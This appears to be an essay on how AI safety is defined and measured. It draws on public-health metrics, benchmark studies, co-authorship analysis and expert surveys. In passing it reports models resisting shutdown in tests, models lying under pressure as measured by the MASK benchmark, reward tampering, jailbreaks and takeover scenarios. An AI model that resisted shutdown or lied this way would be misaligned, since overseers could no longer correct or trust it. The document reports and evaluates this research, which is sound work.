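In the early 1990s, Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and colleagues developed the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which puts death and illness on one scale. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. A minister can use DALYs to help decide whether to spend money on HIV or on back pain, which can't be decided by counting cases.

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

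Researchers calculate the years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths by the years each person could still have expected to live. They calculate the years lived with disability by multiplying the number of people affected by how long the condition lasts and by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a state as bad as death).

Suppose an infection kills 10 people who would each have been expected to live another 30 years, so 300 years of life are lost. It also damages the hearing of 50 people for 10 years. With a disability weight of 0.2, this adds 50 × 10 × 0.2 = 100 years lived with disability. The total is 400 DALYs, so a vaccine that halved all these harms would prevent 200.

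The original method contained two more value judgements. Age weighting made a year of life at 25 count for about 1.5 years and a year at 70 for about 0.7, on the grounds that young and middle-aged adults support children and the old. Discounting reduced the value of future years by 3% a year. Economists also discount future costs, and if planners discounted costs but not health, they could always make a programme look better by postponing it.

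Discounting alone can reverse a decision. Suppose one programme saves a newborn with 80 years to live and another saves two 50-year-olds with 30 years each.

| | Saving the newborn | Saving two 50-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 80 | 60 |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 30.3 | 39.6 |

Critics such as the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson thought it unfair to value a year of life less because of a person's age or because the year came later. The global study for 2010 dropped both adjustments after its leaders consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists. It also replaced the judgements of small panels of health professionals with surveys that asked members of the public which of two people was healthier. With this change, the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2.

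The choice of weights mattered here, as it did for the imaginary safety benchmark. But Murray and colleagues published their weights, so critics could recalculate the results and argue for different weights, and researchers kept using the measure while its values changed.

In AI safety, discounting could largely decide the dispute between the hiring team and the shutdown team. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about one-twentieth as much as a year of life today, so harm to future generations would count for very little. Even without discounting, DALYs would miss much of the hiring team's concern, because a woman who unfairly loses a job may stay healthy.

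### Agreeing on words for medical errors

Patient safety researchers needed common terms once they tried to compare hospitals. In 1999, the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It defined safety as freedom from accidental injury and recommended a nationwide mandatory system for reporting serious harm.

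However, researchers in different countries counted adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care, in different ways. An Australian study found them in about 17% of hospital admissions, and a study in Utah and Colorado found them in about 3%. When researchers from both countries applied the same rules to both studies, the Australian figure fell to about 11%. Most of the remaining gap was in minor injuries, and the rates of death and serious disability were similar. An official who read only the original figures could have concluded that Australian hospitals were several times as dangerous as those in Utah and Colorado.

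WHO started an international programme on patient safety in 2004, and in 2009 published a framework with 48 preferred terms. In the framework, an incident is an event or circumstance that caused a patient unnecessary harm, or could have. If a pharmacist notices the wrong drug before it reaches the patient, that is a near miss. If a nurse gives the patient the drug and it has no noticeable effect, that is a no-harm incident. Hospitals can use these categories whether they fear lawsuits or want to save money.

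The framework was only a step towards a full classification, because hospitals already had their own reporting systems and would have to match those systems to it. WHO later published a much shorter list of basic items for incident reports. AI companies might also find it easier to agree on a few items, such as the system's version and what happened, than on a complete vocabulary for safety.

### A harm that has never happened

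Most of these methods depend on harm that has already occurred, and people who fear human extinction from AI have no cases to count. Epidemiologists wrote a case definition of AIDS after doctors had seen patients, and researchers in New Haven could test syringes to check whether their exchange was working. In Indiana, Pence changed position after an outbreak.

DALYs would not solve this problem, because the expected loss depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can work out from past extinctions. If AI killed 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. At a probability of 1 in 100, the expected loss is 3.2 billion, slightly more than the whole world loses to disease and injury in a year. At 1 in 10,000, it is 32 million, or about 1% of that yearly loss. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born.

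Health officials prepare for diseases that nobody has seen. In 2018, WHO added "Disease X", a name for an unknown future threat, to its list of research priorities. The four notification questions also work for an unknown disease, because they concern an event's features rather than its cause. AI companies could adopt similar questions and report any failure that was serious, unexpected or likely to spread to other systems.

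But officials who see a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases know from earlier epidemics what it may become. When an AI system resists shutdown in a test, researchers have no earlier catastrophe to compare it with. They may all record the event identically and still disagree about whether it was a warning or an accident of the instruction's wording.

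## What studies of published research show

Researchers have begun to study published work on AI safety. They have counted the risks that papers address, traced who writes papers with whom, and checked whether tests labeled "safety" measure the same thing.

### What a search for safety papers finds

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who think the field should not define itself by existential risk, reviewed the literature to see which risks researchers work on. On 1 November 2023, they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Each paper also had to contain a word from a list of terms linked to stages in a system's life, but the list included "model", "data" and "system", so this requirement can't have excluded many papers.

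The search found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. The review excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, applied only to one narrow use, or did not mention a need for safe AI algorithms as part of their motivation. It kept 383 papers, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight types of risk.

| Type of risk, most common first | Example |
|---|---|
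| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels in the training data make a classifier unreliable |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its answers |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system is supposed to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot does damage while it learns by trial and error |
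| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an image so that the system misreads it |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with the signal that rewards it |

The last and smallest group contained papers directly about existential risk and work on corrigibility. The shutdown team's study would probably have been in it too.

This is good evidence that people publish safety research on much besides extinction. The proportions are less informative, because they depend on the search words. In statistics, a "robust" method is one that still works when the data contain a few errors or odd values, so a search for "robust" was bound to return many papers on noise and outliers. The rule about motivation should have removed papers that weren't motivated by safety. But reviewers had to judge each case, and they may sometimes have included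 a paper because its introduction had a sentence about safety-critical uses.

The search also left out "fair", "bias" and "discrimination". It would have found the hiring team's paper only if the abstract contained one of the three chosen words, and the reviewers might then have rejected the paper for covering only one use of AI. The breadth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found is therefore mostly technical. Their method probably also undercounts work on extinction, much of which appears on online forums that they did not search, as they acknowledge. They accept that their labelling may be biased, but think the effect is small because they labelled so many papers. But a consistent bias would affect every paper, so a larger sample would not remove it.

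*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) used a different definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, to select 210 safety benchmarks. Its search terms therefore included "fairness", "bias", "ethics" and "privacy" as well as "safety" and "alignment", and a benchmark for hiring software would have qualified. Reviewers have to choose a definition of the field before they can count the work in it, so the count can't show that the definition is right.

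A wide range of papers also doesn't show that researchers coordinate. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One concerns people, health and society, and the others concern learning by trial and error, classification, and attacks on AI systems. They see this as a sign that AI safety continues older traditions of safety engineering. The same map could describe four groups that seldom read each other's work. A researcher can make classifiers tolerate bad labels without knowing about theorems on machines that resist correction. Many kinds of work went on without an agreed definition, as pluralists would expect, but a list of topics can't show whether the researchers divided the work sensibly.

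### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied the links between researchers directly in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences as well as AIES and FAccT. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

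Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

The study reports that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group, and calls the division a schism. Chance alone does not explain this figure. The network contained 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, so if they had chosen partners without regard to group, about half of their collaborations would have been within one group.

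The 83.1% figure may not describe the whole field, because 51% of the authors in the network count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 collaborations between the two groups, these rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a group. Because this calculation gives the reported figure without a separate group of mixed authors, Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left those authors out or to have assigned each of them to a side. If they left out the mixed authors, the 83.1% describes only people who had never published on the other group's topics, and omits the half of the network most likely to connect the two.

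On the other hand, an author with ten safety papers counts as mixed after matching a single ethics keyword. Some keywords are also hard to assign to one side. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and "truthfulness", while the ethics list includes "transparency" and "misinformation". The hiring team would go from pure ethics to mixed if it described its method as "red teaming", a safety keyword. The share of authors who work seriously on both subjects is therefore probably well below 51%.

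#### Bridges between the groups

Roytburg and Miller also measured the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors, and identified who was on them. Over 85% of these chains ran through just 5% of authors. Their abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but their results count authors. They concluded that contact between the groups is fragile because it depends on a few people.

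To see what chance would produce, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" without changing the network. In a second comparison, they kept each author's number of links but changed which authors were linked.

| | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest cross-group routes through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Shortest cross-group routes through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

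The real figures are only slightly higher than those with shuffled labels. A few prolific people connect most of the others in this network, however they are labelled. The randomised versions are fragile too. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of routes through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both randomised versions.

The distance between authors is better evidence of a divide. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected from shuffled labels. But the figure was 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. Ethics authors were therefore less often this close to each other than to safety authors, perhaps because people in ethics work in smaller or more scattered groups. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group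 was too small to distinguish from chance.

#### Whether the separation does harm

Roytburg and Miller believe that the division leads to fragmented policy, but they did not measure any harm from it, such as duplicated experiments, findings that one group overlooked, or policies that failed because the groups had not talked. They acknowledge that co-authorship shows direct collaboration but not what people learn by reading each other's work. For example, the shutdown team could borrow the hiring team's statistical methods without the two teams writing a paper together.

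Specialists in many sciences co-author papers mainly with each other, so the 83.1% figure may not be unusual. Testing this would require repeating the calculation for two other specialities at the same conferences, such as machine translation and computer vision. Finding out whether the separation is harmful would require a different measure, such as how long a flaw known to one group stays unknown to the other.

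The shared benchmarks that Roytburg and Miller recommend could, for example, require a model to treat demographic groups equally and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it ignore its rules. The two groups of researchers would then have to agree on what counts as passing. Research on existing benchmarks suggests that such agreement is difficult even among people who work on the same kind of harm.

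### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how many safety benchmarks allow a company to claim progress on safety when it has only made its model more capable. A larger model may, for example, do better on a test of truthfulness because it is more capable.

They first needed a measure of general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that its results had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its total on that combination:

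capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, they note that students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

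| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
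| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks examined rose strongly with model capability. On some others, including the last two in the table, more capable models did much worse.

#### A definition based on measurement

Ren and colleagues say that AI safety is poorly defined, and propose limiting it, in machine-learning research, to clearly described goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse, rather than on those that ordinary progress will solve anyway. In their summary of the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they add that there may be little computing power for safety work if AI begins to speed up AI research, so nobody should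 waste it on making models generally smarter.

This definition doesn't match either side of the usual dispute about how broad the field should be. It classifies work by what it changes, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition classifies work by what it aims to do. The hiring study would have a good chance of qualifying, since most of the bias benchmarks had low correlations with capabilities. Much of what companies call alignment work would not qualify, because the models that please users more are largely the more capable ones. Researchers whose work was excluded could also respond with data instead of arguing about motives.

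The proposal is useful as a guide to spending because it addresses where extra effort would help most. It works less well as a definition of a field because it excludes some real reductions in harm. If a patient gets correct advice because a model has become more capable, the patient is safer. Ren and colleagues do not claim that capability makes AI safer overall, since the same progress gives models more knowledge about weapons.

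The correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. A commenter on the summary pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which could explain some of the correlation. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. One of the researchers agreed that correlations found in one set of models may not hold in another, but called them a practical starting point. All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

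Ren and colleagues hope to find training methods that tie safety to capability, so that better models are automatically safer. Under their definition, solving a problem this way would remove it from the field. If every developer adopted a method that made more capable models more willing to shut down, scores on shutdown tests would begin to track capability. Work on shutdown would then stop counting as safety research, although somebody would still have to check that the method worked.

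Whether research on calibration counted as AI safety would also depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers 70% confidence. In language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%, because it leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues would reply that researchers should choose the measure that isolates the property they care about.

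Much of the same team later did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They gave models a reason to say something false, then asked neutral questions to establish what the models treated as true. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted those answers. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A developer who used "truthful" for both could have reported steady improvement while its models became more likely to lie under pressure.

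A definition that requires measurement also excludes any problem that nobody has built a test for yet. Ren and colleagues left out several areas, such as transparency and hidden "trojan" behaviour, for lack of well-established benchmarks. They distrust long chains of abstract argument about how AI models will behave, but grant that early speculation produced the useful idea of corrigibility. It is hard to see how that work could have counted as safety research under their definition at the time.

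### Tests that share a label

If a common definition were enough to produce common standards, benchmarks built from similar definitions should agree. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) chose five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an AI model with instructions for judging the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected responses from 13 models to all five sets of prompts, then had every scorer judge every response.

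The scorers often disagreed about the same responses. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treated almost anything that looked like an answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer required specific harmful details. The companies' policies had supplied similar lists of harms but did not specify how much help a model must give before it has done something wrong. Changing the scorer generally altered the results more than changing the prompts did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they tested so few models.

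Agreement also varied with the kind of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. People can probably agree more easily on whether a response helps a fraudster than on whether a remark is hateful, because the latter depends on context. Groups that want a common standard might therefore do well to start with fraud. The choice of benchmark mattered most for models in the middle of the ranking. The safest model stayed near the top throughout, but the rank of one built for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places.

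In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks meant to measure similar things, dropped eight that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings, and checked whether the rest ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often agreed weakly or not at all. Two tests that both used an AI judge tended to resemble each other more than two tests of the same concept.

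BBQ, a widely used test of bias, can be misleading because its scores may partly reflect reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies that release models often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so a model that reasons better may be mistaken for a fairer one. Ren and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in the BBQ questions that the text does answer, although scores on most of the other bias tests they examined did not closely follow capability.

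Tests that agree only weakly may still be sound. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several parts that vary independently. A model could rank job applicants fairly and still give women worse medical advice, in which case two sound tests of bias would disagree. Using the word "bias" for both would then cause the same confusion on a small scale that using "safety" causes across the whole field.

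In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that three safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, ranked the same 18 models differently. They had expected this because one benchmark tests whether a model can recognise danger in a record of events, another whether it resists instructions planted by an attacker, and the third whether it will carry out a harmful task. On the main measure of the danger-recognition test, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of 21 real models.

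They also warn about small samples. With seven models, they saw what looked like a trade-off between recognising safe records correctly and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Such caution is uncommon. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The correlations that Ren and colleagues calculated from 26 models deserve some of the same caution, at least where they are moderate.

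Benchmarks also share gaps. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of their 210 benchmarks test only for risks already known to researchers, and that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A model that fails by being rude can therefore get the same score as one that fails by explaining how to make a poison. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to weigh likelihood and severity, as safety engineers do.

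Yu and colleagues began with a single broad definition of AI safety but concluded that safety "is not a unitary concept". They ask designers to name the particular harm each benchmark tests and to state whose values decide what counts as harmful. Some benchmark suites instead combine their results into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) gives the example of HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a number that people commonly read as a measurement of a model's safety. That number depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. An employer choosing hiring software would learn more from the separate result on discrimination, if that test measures discrimination and not general reasoning.

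## What interviews, surveys and experiments show

Published papers show what researchers have worked on, but not what they hoped to achieve or what they think of other people's aims. Interviews and surveys can reveal more about both, but researchers who say they agree may never work together.

### What 17 experts wanted

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the field might prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. All the interviewees took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so they resemble the catastrophe community that Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine. If a shared goal were enough to produce a shared plan, the interviewees should have had one.

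But they expected different catastrophes. They most often took the phrase to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without anyone dying. Seven accepted, to some degree, the familiar story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control. Nora Belrose put the chance of that at about 1%, and worried more about extreme, irreversible inequality, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in institutions such as banks, and that the economy would then collapse.

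These expectations can lead to opposite advice. Belrose and another interviewee both wanted to avoid an existential catastrophe. Belrose wanted developers to release AI models openly so that elites could not control them, while the other interviewee saw the misuse of open models as an existential threat in itself.

| Issue | In favour | Against or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The story of takeover by misaligned AI | 7 | 2 |
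| Regulating AI development | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability as a research priority | 6 | 2 |
| Slowing AI development | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 1 | 3 |

The numbers are small partly because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. McLean chose interviewees for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority and how easy they were to reach. McLean advises readers not to give the results much weight. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential AI safety organisation, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

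Eight interviewees thought the field was too insular, and two of them mentioned its relations with AI ethics. Adam Gleave said that many of the technical problems are the same, since stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a good test of alignment methods. He added that both groups want more testing, independent audits and safety criteria that a system must meet before release. These shared demands resemble the law on outside auditors that the hiring team and the shutdown team could both support. But an interview can't show whether the safety and ethics groups have ever campaigned for such a law together.

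It is also unclear how many of the complaints are self-criticism. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the study, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, guessed that people making some of the complaints had in mind the people making others. If so, the list of mistakes consists partly of rival factions' criticisms of each other.

### How a community comes to share beliefs

People can also coordinate through shared habits, without a written definition. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine how this community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career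 advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

One example is an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the community's forums. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The student never has to accept a definition of AI safety.

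In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Many of the people the team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and tended to read the same few books. They published much of their research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's posts.

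These habits help people divide work and pool resources. Shared books give people a common vocabulary, forums show who is working on what, and career advisers direct newcomers to jobs. But these habits also tend to make people alike, and someone who has read different books may struggle to join in. Four of McLean's interviewees complained that people in the field don't think enough for themselves, in some cases because they defer to a few leaders.

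Ahmed and colleagues describe a coherent community, while McLean found the field more divided than an outsider might expect. The findings differ partly because Ahmed and colleagues identified a community by its common ideas and then studied how it maintains them, whereas McLean looked for people with different opinions. People can also share books, funders and moral convictions and still disagree about whether to pause AI development.

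Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics mostly aside, so their work can't show whether AI safety is unusual. Researchers in AI ethics may also have favourite books, trusted funders and assumptions that newcomers learn to share.

### Similar worries, different evidence

In the 2026 survey *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues presented 93 researchers from several disciplines with four scenarios about dangers that concern both the hiring team and the shutdown team. In one, biased AI tools influence decisions in courts, medicine and hiring. In another, AI systems with the wrong goals cause humanity to lose control of its future or die out. The other two are about programmers losing their skills and about languages disappearing.

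The researchers rated biased decisions and extinction as more serious risks than the other two scenarios, with averages of 2.97 for the first pair and 2.27 for the second on a five-point scale. Risk ratings did not differ significantly between technical researchers, social scientists, governance specialists and philosophers. But the researchers thought biased decisions were more likely than extinction to have already appeared, giving them average likelihood ratings of 3.07 and 1.26.

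This is encouraging for anyone who wants a broad field, because it suggests that people can take both dangers seriously at once. But the survey split 93 people into four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which people hostile to combining the two subjects are probably less likely to attend.

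Disciplines did differ over what makes good evidence. For each scenario, participants rated several research methods. To study biased decisions, for example, a researcher could test whether a transparency feature makes human judges fairer, or could run the AI on standard bias datasets without human participants. Technical researchers favored studies with human participants less than social scientists did. They also reported the least collaboration with other disciplines, which is consistent with the separation the co-authorship study found.

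Seventeen follow-up interviews suggest why. Some researchers had reasonable doubts about the design of existing human studies, while others knew little about interviews and fieldwork. Cost mattered too. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, and another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. A third worried about being taken less seriously as a theorist because colleagues might dismiss human studies as "'woman' research".

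A common definition of AI safety would solve few of these problems. The hiring team and the shutdown team could agree on what the field is for and still reject each other's evidence. They would benefit more from training in each other's methods and from grants that pay for human studies. But Bo and colleagues warn that merely requiring such studies could lead to "human-washing", in which researchers recruit participants for appearances and learn little from them.

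### Which risks experts put first

Priorities varied widely in the largest of these expert surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their ratings.

Each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. The most popular choice appeared on 26.8%, so almost three-quarters of the experts left it out.

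| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

They agreed much more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the median expert held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. Pluralists would welcome this, because people with different priorities want action from the same organisations. But two experts who both hold governments responsible may want quite different laws. Saeri and colleagues also define consensus generously, as 90% of experts being within one point of the median on a five-point scale. If the median is 4, an expert who called developers only moderately responsible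 would still count towards the consensus.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Without additional precautions, they put it at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Only some of these resemble the takeover scenarios that people often associate with catastrophic risk, so a field devoted to preventing catastrophes could be quite broad.

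However, the estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The study's examples include more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe. One expert might have thought of a stock market crash and another of a pandemic, so their answers are hard to compare.

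Experts also differ over what others get wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), respondents named what they saw as the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said people rule it out as impossible. Another said people expect it to come from rogue AI, when it could come from harms to society that accumulate slowly. These are selected answers, so they can't show how common either opinion is.

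Such surveys are better evidence that experts worry about a broad range of risks than that they see those risks as one field. An expert might consider all 24 risks serious and still prefer to call only a few of them "AI safety".

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics of the focus on existential risk often say it distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, a broad field has a serious problem, because one part of it would succeed at the expense of another.

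*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates one version of this claim into two steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. Both steps are questionable. The release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may then have made people more worried about extinction. More investment in AI also need not stop anyone from dealing with its present harms.

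Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler claim, that frightening stories about AI's future make the public care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first and third included only Americans, and the second included equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

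One group of participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how much they would matter.

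| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.*

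The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some tests will appear to succeed by chance. The third study had more participants and did not find the same effect, but it included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

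The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not greatly reduce people's concern about other harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read the headlines only once. Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich article, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

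#### Concern is not a budget

Participants can rate both kinds of harm higher because the main test doesn't make them choose between the two. But funders have to choose, and researchers, journalists and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and what regulators attend to.

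In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed complains that the belief in building artificial general intelligence to solve social problems attracts far more funding than work on AI's everyday harms. An interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* similarly said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

Unequal funding does not by itself show that one group has taken money from the other. If a donor who fears extinction pays for the shutdown study, the hiring team loses money only if the donor would otherwise have funded its work. Such a loss is more plausible at a public agency with a fixed budget. Ahmed told Overthink that people in the AI safety community had helped to create grant pools of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation. An investigator could check whether the foundation's grants for work on bias shrank when that money became available, and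 compare them with grants in subjects that AI safety did not affect. That would test the claim far more directly than another survey of the public.

#### Testing the message

Campaigners also want to know which harms move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't relate extinction to their own lives. After testing messages, they concluded that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

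This is compatible with the results of Hoes and Gilardi, since a headline can make extinction seem more possible without making anyone join a campaign. It could also tempt a group that fears extinction to recruit supporters by talking about jobs. Those supporters might later discover that the group's proposals do little to protect employment. That would resemble a conflationary alliance, except that the leaders would know about the misunderstanding.

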